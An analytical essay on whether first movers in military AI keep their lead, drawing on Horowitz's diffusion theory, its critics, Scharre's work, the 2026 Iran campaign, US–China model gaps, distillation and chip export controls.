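# First-mover advantage in military AI: the views of Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre

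## Why some military leads last: Horowitz's theory of 2010

First-mover advantage in military artificial intelligence (AI) is the benefit a country gains from having a military use of AI before its rivals do. It lasts only until they match the capability or find a way to counter it. China's government used the phrase in its 2017 national AI strategy and set out to build such an advantage. Americans such as the retired Marine general John Allen have urged the United States to get ahead and stay there. Whether going first is worth the money depends on how soon others catch up. A fast follower, a country that lets another go first (or loses the race) and quickly copies the result, may end up with much the same forces for less money.

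Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studies how new ways of fighting spread between countries. He worked at the Department of Defense early in his career and returned during the Biden administration as deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 and led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. His book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) starts from the resources needed for AI power: data, computing power, talent and institutions.

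Horowitz bases his answer on a general theory he developed before the current wave of AI. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he tried to explain why some new ways of fighting spread fast and others hardly spread at all.

### Inventing a device and changing how a force fights

Horowitz defines a military innovation as a major change in how a force organizes and fights that lets it get more power out of its capabilities, as distinct from an invention, which is only a new device. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) illustrates the difference with Prussia. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe gained access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project force quickly, and other armies then reorganized to do the same.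 Prussia therefore had a lead in use, a period when its forces could use the equipment effectively and its rivals' forces could not. It did not have a technical lead, which would have required having the equipment before its rivals did.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology or a way of fighting from its first user to others, erodes such leads. It often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-takers adopt early, most adopters follow in a rush, and stragglers come last. Horowitz dates the start of diffusion from the "demonstration point", when a first mover's action shows other states roughly what the innovation can do. For nuclear weapons, that point was the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*.

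### What an innovation demands

Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, two things decide who adopts an innovation and how fast: the money it takes and the organizational change it takes.

Financial intensity is the cost of adopting a technology. Horowitz assesses it mainly by the unit price of the hardware, and also by whether the technology has civilian uses, because civilian demand lowers the barrier to adoption. Merchants wanted fast shipping, for example, so dense railroad networks were built around the world, and no army could keep an advantage in railroads for long. Stealth technology has no commercial market, is expensive and is very complex, so few countries can copy it.

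Organizational capital is a military's ability to change its tasks, training, promotions and structure, and it is much harder to observe. The idea comes from business research, where analysts estimate it by subtracting a firm's physical assets from its stock-market value. Armies have no share price, so Horowitz looks for indirect signs:

- **Critical task.** This is the job an organization believes it exists to do, and Horowitz reads it from internal documents. A force that confuses its purpose with a favorite method will struggle to give up the method. The US Army in Vietnam was so attached to overwhelming firepower that it measured success in body counts and had trouble taking up counterinsurgency.
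- **Experimentation.** Horowitz uses budget data to see how much a military spends on trying out new ideas.
- **Organizational age.** For a national military he counts the years since the last change of regime or the last major war the country lost. Older organizations, he reasons, have more people whose careers depend on the current way of fighting and who can block a new one.

Horowitz judges how much organizational capital an innovation demands by how much the first mover had. The Yale reviewer finds the organizational side of the theory too loosely defined and warns that it invites circular reasoning, in which a military's success is taken as proof that it had the capacity to succeed. Horowitz recognizes this danger and insists on measuring an organization's capacity just before the innovation appears. This deals with the problem for adopters but helps less with the innovation itself,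 since he still infers its demands from whoever happened to go first.

After a rival demonstrates an innovation, a government can try to adopt it, try to counter it, ally with the first mover, ally with others against it, or turn neutral. As the financial and organizational demands rise, fewer states try to adopt the innovation and more turn to the alternatives. Adoption succeeds only if the state's money and organizational capital exceed what the innovation requires. Geography, threats, domestic politics and the state's information about the innovation also shape the choice, but Horowitz takes these as given.

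The Yale reviewer thinks the theory's weak spot is that it leaves out how badly a state wants a military innovation. North Korea has nuclear weapons even though it is one of the poorest countries in the world, while South Korea dropped its nuclear program once the United States extended its nuclear umbrella. The objection is a good one for nuclear weapons, because a single device changes a country's position and takes comparatively little skill to use. It is weaker for ways of fighting that take years of practice, such as operating a carrier fleet, because a state can want them badly and still lack the skill.

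### Who gains, and for how long

Horowitz concludes that expensive innovations help countries that are already rich, while cheap ones threaten them. He also concludes that organizationally demanding innovations give the first mover a longer edge, because a rival cannot simply buy organizational changes such as a new promotion system. An innovation can be high or low in both cost and organizational demand, which gives four combinations.

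| Cost | Organizational demand | Who gains | How long the first mover's edge lasts | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Rich states that can also reorganize | Longest | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states in general | Short against rich rivals, long against poor ones | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Newer, more flexible actors, at the expense of established ones | Long against rigid rivals, short against flexible ones | Suicide terrorism |
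| Low | Low | Almost anyone, at the expense of the leading powers | Shortest | None |

How long a lead lasts in the two mixed rows depends on the rival, because cost also slows diffusion. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but most states still have no nuclear weapons. Horowitz studied no innovation that was both cheap and easy to absorb, so the entries in the bottom row follow from the two rules alone. This gap makes the theory harder to apply to software.

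Horowitz worries most about innovations that demand a lot of reorganization. In *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview for a CNAS blog, he argued that the routines a leading military developed to master the last way of fighting can hold it back while more adaptable rivals change. His example was blitzkrieg, the German style of fast combined attack that defeated France in 1940. He thought the United States could face the same trouble if unmanned aircraft or cyber operations made its carriers, fighters and bombers less important.

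### The aircraft carrier

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, and its officers saw the carrier as a platform for the battleships' spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies, which had less at stake in the battleship, came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield with striking power of its own. This way of using the ship, rather than the ship itself, was the innovation, and Britain never led in it despite its technical lead.

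Naval historians give much the same account. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, the three navies had similar opportunities in aviation between the wars, but the Royal Navy lost its early lead because it failed to adapt its command structure and doctrine. American carrier aviation was fragile at first, and its doctrine was uncertain. It became the center of American sea power only through learning in combat.

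Carrier operations remained hard to copy even after everyone could see the right way to use a carrier. A navy has to run the ship, launch and land planes, and coordinate all of this with the rest of the fleet. In his 2018 article, Horowitz attributes the difficulty to combining these tasks. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed. By 2018, China's navy had been working on them for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

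Most other countries never tried to build carriers. They stopped competing for naval power, sided with the United States, or looked for a cheaper way to threaten its ships. Strategic Studies Quarterly's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, quotes Horowitz's judgment that submarines and anti-ship missiles have been a far more popular response than carriers.

How long the American lead in carriers has lasted depends on how one defines successful adoption. The Yale reviewer complains that Horowitz counts a country as a successful adopter only if it operates something like an American supercarrier with its full escort. Only the United States meets that standard, which makes its lead look absolute. On a graded scale, France would come close with the smaller *Charles de Gaulle*, and Britain would get some credit too. Rivals can also reduce the American advantage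 without building a matching fleet, if their submarines and missiles are good enough to keep carriers away from a coast.

### The other cases and the main test

Horowitz places the battle fleets of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries in the middle on both cost and organizational demand. The dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship that Britain launched in 1906, was so much better than earlier ships that older fleets lost much of their value. This helped Germany, which had started behind, gain ground because it had no large outdated fleet to convert or abandon.

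A military lead that rests on cost shrinks as the cost falls. Nuclear weapons are very expensive and require little organizational change, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. The cost has since fallen as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, so new states have acquired them.

Horowitz also treats suicide terrorism as a military innovation for non-state groups, because it forces them to change whom they recruit and how they train them. A bomb costs only about $150 by one often-cited estimate, but the organizational burden is heavy, since a group must persuade members to kill themselves and then replace them. Groups also need to know how to carry out such attacks. Al-Qaeda had money, committed members and weapons, but in the 1990s it still sent operatives to learn from the Lebanese group Hezbollah before its own first major attack.

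This case provides much of the book's statistical evidence. So few countries adopted carrier warfare that Horowitz had to rely on case studies and simple counts, but terrorist groups are numerous enough for regression analysis. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, an article Horowitz published the same year as the book, gives the details. He started with a database of 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He then tested whether a group's organizational age predicted adoption, controlling for its motivation, region and links to al-Qaeda.

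Horowitz found that older groups were less likely to adopt the innovation, but mainly among religious groups. Going by the coefficients in his fullest model, each additional year of age cut a religious group's odds of adoption by about a tenth. The estimated probability was between 50 and 60 percent in a religious group's first five years, 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. Among non-religious groups, the probability was low throughout and age made no significant difference. Horowitz's explanation is that know-how spread between groups through religious networks, so a group's flexibility mattered only if it had access to that knowledge.

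Suicide terrorism spread slowly at first and then quickly. Horowitz's list shows seven groups adopting it between 1982 and 1994, and eight in 2004 alone. Established organizations often adopted it late or not at all. The Palestinian group Fatah did so well after its younger rival Hamas. The Provisional IRA, which dated from 1969 and counted the safety of its own volunteers among its criteria for a successful operation, never did.

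### The dispute over the terrorism data

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, re-examined this evidence in *The spread of military innovations* (2014). They concluded that the case does not support the theory once one corrects the research design. Horowitz published a reply in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli quoted and answered it point by point in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity"* (2015).

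Their most damaging complaint is about how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group no longer existed by then. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year therefore scores 23, as if it had had two decades to grow a bureaucracy. The variable actually measures how recently a group formed. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when suicide bombing was already famous, and some may have formed with the tactic in mind. That timing could explain the correlation even if flexibility played no part.

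The Gillis made two changes. First, they replaced age with size, arguing that the business research behind the theory is mostly about the troubles of large firms. They sorted groups into four bands, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand. The theory, as they read it, predicted that larger groups would be less likely to adopt suicide attacks, but size had either no effect or a positive one. Second, they added a measure of how much each group stood to gain from suicide attacks. Horowitz had assumed that every terrorist group had an interest in them, so any group that didn't use them must have been unable to adopt them. The Gillis used the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks cannot reach well-protected targets. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt. With that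 measure included, the theory's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

Horowitz replied that his critics had misread him. He argued that size was the wrong test because his theory draws on a broader literature than the work on large firms. He said its main prediction is that groups that already existed by 1981 adopted suicide bombing less often than groups that formed later. He ran new models that accounted for when groups stopped being active and excluded those that had disappeared before 1987. He also doubted that armored vehicles mattered much, since suicide bombers mostly strike static targets such as bases and police stations, and sometimes buses.

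The Gillis have the stronger argument about age. A prediction that compares groups founded before and after 1981 is about generations, and the later generation might adopt suicide attacks more often simply because it had more examples to imitate. Horowitz has a point about armored vehicles, and the Gillis grant that the measure is imperfect. They answer that a noisy measure should weaken a correlation rather than create one, and that about three-quarters of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well protected. However, their vehicle data stop in 2001, before most of the groups adopted suicide attacks.

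The Gillis still think organizations matter. They call the book a cornerstone of the field, and in separate work they found that organizational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare. They dispute the terrorism case. But that was the only case with enough observations for a proper statistical test, and without it the claim that organizational difficulty prolongs a lead rests largely on the history of a few navies.

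## How quickly rivals can copy military AI

Horowitz's book included no military innovation that was both cheap and easy to absorb. AI might be one, since software costs almost nothing to copy. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the 2018 article that applies his theory to AI, Horowitz described one future in which rivals catch up quickly and another in which they don't. He tried to identify what would determine which one happens, but did not commit to either.

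### Why AI resembles electricity

Horowitz compares AI with electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than with a missile or a tank. It is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, and its military effect depends on what a force builds with it. AI can steer a drone, help commanders coordinate an operation, or interpret information. Project Maven, a Pentagon program, began by using AI to pick out objects in drone video. That software works much like the software that tags vacation photos, so progress on one helps the other.

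In 2018 no military had reorganized around AI, and Horowitz thought AI had not yet reached the stage the tank was at in the First World War. He had built his theory for finished innovations, whose cost and organizational demands a researcher can look up, so he had to guess at both for AI.

He limited the article to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Over the following two decades, he expected these systems to affect armed forces more than any other kind of AI, and experts disagreed about whether more general systems were near or centuries away. In the surveys he cites, only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049.

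### If military AI is dual-use

Horowitz expects leads to be short in dual-use AI, which is AI whose military uses rest on commercial technology. Companies can profit by copying each other, and many researchers publish their methods. Google, for example, opened its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015. A finished algorithm is also easy to move. Horowitz's example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone flown by a pilot on the ground. A version that flew itself would differ only in its software, so it would look the same from outside.

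Competition would then involve many countries. Horowitz thinks companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could lead or quickly follow, and that countries with plenty of money and few recruits, such as Australia, have their own reasons to replace soldiers with machines. The late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity therefore seems to him a closer comparison. He doubts the popular comparison with the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes.

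If nobody can stay ahead in quality, militaries may compete on numbers again, after decades of buying fewer but better weapons. They would also differ in how well they used the same technology. In 1940, Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but only Germany combined them in blitzkrieg.

### If military AI is militarily exclusive

Militarily exclusive AI rests on often secret research that is useful only to armed forces. Rivals have to steal the technology or reconstruct it from what they can observe. Some components are not for sale, and building them may take classified knowledge. Even an algorithm with a civilian equivalent needs protection against hacking and spoofing, in which an enemy feeds it false signals. Systems integration, the work of making the algorithm function together with sensors, weapons and communications, may be hard enough to deter many militaries.

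Horowitz's main example is battle management, software that coordinates an operation at machine speed. He saw no obvious commercial counterpart, other than an algorithm that ran a whole factory. The first country to develop it could hold a substantial lead, and only the leading military powers, such as the United States, China and Russia, would compete. If China's military developed such algorithms before the United States did, or was more willing to use them, it could shift the balance of power in the Asia-Pacific.

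Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, the critics of Horowitz's terrorism data, make the best argument for this scenario. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that complex modern weapons have become harder to imitate. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a small flaw in one can cause trouble in another. Engineering teams learn much of how to prevent this through experience, so stolen blueprints help less than one might expect. Imperial Germany soon matched Britain's dreadnought, but China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with the help of a globalized economy and cyber espionage.

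The argument applies only partly to AI. A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can run it on suitable hardware. A system that connects the model to radars, satellites and weapons is much more like the F-22.

### The cost of compute

The cost of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, could speed or slow the spread of military AI. Horowitz reasoned in 2018 that training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of hardware, while running it takes far less. If computing keeps getting cheaper, more countries with technology companies can train their own algorithms. If training stays too expensive for companies in most countries, even dual-use AI will spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and the first mover will keep its edge for longer.

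In his 2020 essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz came closer to a conclusion than he had two years earlier, judging that first-mover advantages would be limited in most applications. He wrote that the relative cost of computing had begun to fall, and that a competitor who knows someone has built an algorithm for a task has good reason to try, even without knowing how it was done. He expected specialized uses to be less common but to give much larger advantages, and his example was again the management of a complex battle.

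The essay also questions whether China's huge population gives it a military advantage in data. Consumer records do little to train an algorithm for logistics or front-line operations. Horowitz thought the American military's decades of fighting would provide more useful data.

### Commercial models in the Iran war

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026, tested his favorite example. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir developed out of Project Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* includes Palantir's list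 of Maven's basic functions, among them battlespace management and generative AI.

Claude's role was narrower than the target counts suggest, so this case is weaker evidence against Horowitz than it looks. A source familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News, for *How the military is using AI in war*, that it mainly sifted and summarized intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. Summarizing documents is an ordinary office task. The rest of Maven was more specifically military. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it merged radar signals, drone and satellite images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield.

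The war therefore fits both scenarios. The language model was dual-use, and the Pentagon treated it as replaceable. Kane and Chaudhry report that after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said US forces used Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, in the strikes. Maven is harder to replace. All US combatant commands use it, and the Pentagon's AI chief says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

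Iran's side also had access to commercial AI. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to try to target US naval forces. A rival does not need to copy a model if it can rent one or evade the supplier's checks.

Two of Horowitz's assumptions from 2018 look dated. These models are not narrow AI, since each handles many different tasks, and they are not always cheap to run. Maven's daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but whether the department could keep up with demand for computing. A single query may still be cheap, as Horowitz expected, but a country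 that copies a model also needs a great deal of hardware before its whole force can use it.

A capability that Iran could not match did not bring a quick victory either. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with winning.

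### How far behind the followers are

The military systems depend partly on commercial models, so the gap between rivals' models roughly caps the part of any military lead that comes from the models. Researchers measure this gap by comparing scores on standard tests and estimating how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

They compare American models with Chinese ones, and closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The research group Epoch AI tracks both gaps and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Its *Open-weight models* page collects its estimates for open and closed models. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,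 analysis finds* reported a separate estimate by the UK's AI safety institute for hacking skills.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) produced its own figure by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI assumed that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), then chose the capability of each model and the difficulty of each task to best fit all the results.

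| Published | Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Chinese behind US models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Open-weight behind closed, general ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US models, five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
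| August 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK institute, reported by Semafor |
| October 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The estimated gap depends a good deal on the choice of test. Based on DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about two months behind, compared with eight months in CAISI's estimate. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to how V4 Pro would handle unfamiliar work.

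A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so its odds were more than ten times as high. Scores can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, using a leaderboard on which users vote for the answer they prefer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) presented that gap as near parity.

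These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies could keep their best models for themselves or a few customers, and China may have systems it does not show. Still, a lag of three to eight months is much shorter than the decades that rivals have spent on carriers. The dual-use scenario has been right so far about the models themselves.

AI has also spread beyond the two leaders, as Horowitz expected. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Any country with enough hardware can build on these models.

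### What distillation contributes

Chinese labs have kept up on much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By Horowitz's 2018 reasoning, compute costs that high should have slowed diffusion more than they have.

Part of the explanation is that labs copy each other's ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. Horowitz described this effect in 2020, writing that knowing something can be done helps others do it. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Richer labs also copy ideas from poorer ones, and a lab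 that copies a method still has to spend months on a new training run while the leader moves on.

Distillation helps the follower more. In distillation, the follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it can skip part of the compute-intensive search for patterns in raw data. It doesn't need access to the stronger model's code or weights. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI estimates, on admittedly thin evidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

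Distillation has limits. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 71.5 percent to 62.1 percent for a slightly smaller model and 33.8 percent for a tiny one. Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. They also depend on a leader that lets others use its best model. A lab that relied on distillation alone could follow the leader closely but would have trouble getting ahead.

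Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that distillation is a direct military problem, because American systems such as Maven depend on models whose answers rivals can harvest without breaching any Pentagon network. Elbaum grants that having the best model is necessary for an edge in the field but does not guarantee one.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs, according to Epoch AI. Elbaum calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI's estimate is consistent with that, but under it distillation makes up for only part of the Chinese labs' compute shortage, and their own engineering makes up for the rest.

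A steady lead may not protect the leader much. On a Stanford FSI podcast, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, one speaker pointed out that even a follower who stays six to nine months behind eventually gets capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. Hacking is already an example. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

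### Pressure to race

Horowitz expected pressure to race whether AI spread slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, each country fears that a rival will gain a lead it cannot overcome, and if it spreads quickly, each must keep advancing to avoid falling behind. Progress in AI is also harder to observe than a carrier under construction, so governments tend to assume the worst. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of the same lag differ fourfold, which shows how uncertain such assessments can be.

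The fear exists in China as well. Chinese military researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike their country's nuclear missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 studies, as reported in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026).

American fears of China's AI may be exaggerated. The title of Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) alludes to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Vagle disputes the argument that China will win the AI race if the United States slows its own development, because he thinks it is based on a misreading of what China can do.

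The figures on models and compute support him up to a point. Chinese labs have trailed the frontier, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may be widening. But these figures measure only a technical lead. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls such a lead effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb what the labs produce in months. China could be eight months behind in models and still be the first to use a particular capability well.

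## What can prolong a lead, and what wastes it

A country can have the best AI models and still be slow to put them to military use. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre argued that a country needs data, compute, talent and institutions both to develop the best AI and to use it militarily. He thought the United States could keep large advantages in two of the four. By 2026 he no longer expected a lasting lead in the technology, and argued instead for a short lead and a military quick enough to use it.

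### The four resources in 2023

Scharre's list follows from the workings of machine learning, the technique behind current AI. A model needs data, hardware and an algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview about his book, Scharre said that algorithms are very hard to keep from rivals, so an advantage has to come from the data or the hardware. People then have to turn these into useful applications, and their organizations have to let them.

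| Resource | What it contributes | Who Scharre thought was ahead in 2023 | Could the lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples a model learns from | No clear leader | No lead to hold |
| Compute | The power to train and run large models | United States, by a wide margin | Yes, through control of chip production |
| Talent | The researchers and engineers | United States, by a wide margin | Yes, if immigrants keep coming |
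| Institutions | Turning the other three into working applications | No clear leader | No lead to hold |

Scharre thought a company's user base mattered more than a country's population, which many people expected to give China an edge in data. Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users around the world, while China's WeChat had 1.2 billion. Data also transfers badly between tasks. Pictures of Chinese faces do little to help a system recognize other faces, and nothing to help one fly a fighter aircraft. In 2020, Horowitz had already made much the same point about consumer records.

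The American lead in talent came from immigration. Over half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90 percent of those who took a doctorate there stayed. Scharre reasoned that the United States, with 330 million people, would always struggle against China's 1.4 billion if it relied on its own citizens, but that it could recruit from the world's 8 billion. This lead may already be shrinking. Researchers of Chinese origin increasingly choose to work in China, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

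Both militaries had set up special units to bring in technology from commercial firms. Scharre described an American start-up that used machine learning to identify objects in radar images. One of its first hires had to be a compliance officer. It eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, which could afford the overhead of working with the Pentagon.

### Why chips give leverage

When Scharre published the book, China was importing over $400 billion worth of chips a year and, like the United States, made none of the most advanced ones. Taiwan made 90 percent of those, using American technology. The leverage over China comes from the machines that make chips. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together controlled 90 percent of the market for this equipment, and one Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips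 require. If the three governments block sales, China has to learn to build some of the most complex machines in the world itself. In Horowitz's terms, the export controls deliberately raise the financial intensity of AI for China.

Scharre was less sure about banning the chips themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he praised the Biden administration's controls on equipment but had "some concerns" about those on chips. Siddarth (2023), reviewing the book in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, notes that Scharre wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips, and a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to end its dependence. Gross, in *Comment on Scharre*, lists as an open question how far export controls push a rival to do the research it needs to catch up.

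### Why resources are not enough

The four "battlegrounds" are better described as resources, and a country can have plenty of them without gaining much military power. Gross likens the book to the resource-based view of business strategy, in which a firm's advantage comes from what it controls. Gross also raises the standard objection to that view, that a firm must make its resources work together. The Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater program both tried to combine many pieces of equipment into one large system, and both failed because of their complexity.

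Scharre's fourth item, institutions, partly meets this objection, since institutions combine the other three. Siddarth calls institutions the most important battleground. But then the four are not really comparable, because data, compute and talent limit what a military could do with AI, while institutions determine how close it gets to that limit.

Gross also points out that a war can quickly change who is ahead. Germany led in military technology at the start of the Second World War, but the United States led at the end because it already had scientists and factories to mobilize. He therefore agrees with Scharre that a country should build up such resources before it needs them.

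### A shorter lead in 2026

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), written after the spring campaign against Iran, Scharre now judged that the United States and China were essentially at parity in AI. Chinese companies were only a few months behind and used distillation to keep up. American forces had been ahead in using language models to analyze intelligence and plan strikes, but he expected China's military to have equally capable models within months.

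He thinks it matters more which military adopts a capability first. One of his examples of slow adoption is the tank. As late as 1943, the general in charge of the US Army's ground forces was still arguing that tanks should support the infantry and that the blitzkrieg through France had been an aberration.

"Parity" overstates how close China is, since the US government's testers put the gap at about eight months in May 2026. Scharre already held a similar view in 2023, when he called the playing field level and thought China was often only months behind breakthroughs such as ChatGPT. His view of chips has changed more. In 2023 he said that China simply could not compete at the frontier without advanced hardware. By 2026 Chinese labs were close behind the frontier with far less hardware, and he conceded that distillation cancels out the American advantage in the most advanced capabilities.

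He still supports chip controls, but puts more weight on a different reason. Armed forces need compute to run models as well as to train them, and he compares a country's total compute to its manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If China's military can copy a model but cannot run it for most of its units, the United States can stay ahead in using AI even with almost no technical lead. This argument is better than the one from 2023, because distillation does not reduce the hardware a force needs for daily use. It assumes that the Pentagon has enough compute of its own, and the Pentagon's AI chief worries that it may not.

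Scharre's position on chips has also hardened. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026. None had arrived by April, but Scharre wants the ban restored. He also wants Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their equipment controls, because China has made progress with older lithography machines that remain unrestricted. To counter distillation, he wants Congress to let AI companies share information about it without antitrust risk, and he supports sanctions on the Chinese entities involved. A ban on sales would still leave China other ways to use the chips, such as remote access. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access on November 16.

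Scharre does not expect these measures to produce a lasting lead. He hopes that they, together with companies' decisions to hold back their most dangerous models, can extend a three-month lead to 18 months. The two figures measure different things. Three months is Epoch AI's October 2025 figure for open-weight models. The 18 months seem to come from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimated in April 2026 that the best hacking capabilities of the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. Neither figure measures the effect of export controls or sanctions, and Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the lag in hacking was only six to seven months, so 18 months is best read as a target.

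### What a longer lead would buy

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the leader needs 24 months to field a capability once it has the technology, and that the follower needs 18. Both fielding times are assumptions. The leader's lead in use is then:

technical lead + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

| Technical lead | Leader fields it | Follower gets the technology | Follower fields it | Result |
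|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 24 | Month 3 | Month 21 | Follower is 3 months earlier |
| 18 months | Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 36 | Leader is 12 months earlier |

The leader needs a six-month technical lead to break even, because it takes six months longer than its rival to field the technology. Cutting its own fielding time by a month helps as much as delaying the rival by a month. It could therefore get a 12-month lead in use without export controls by keeping its three-month technical lead and cutting its fielding time from 24 months to nine.

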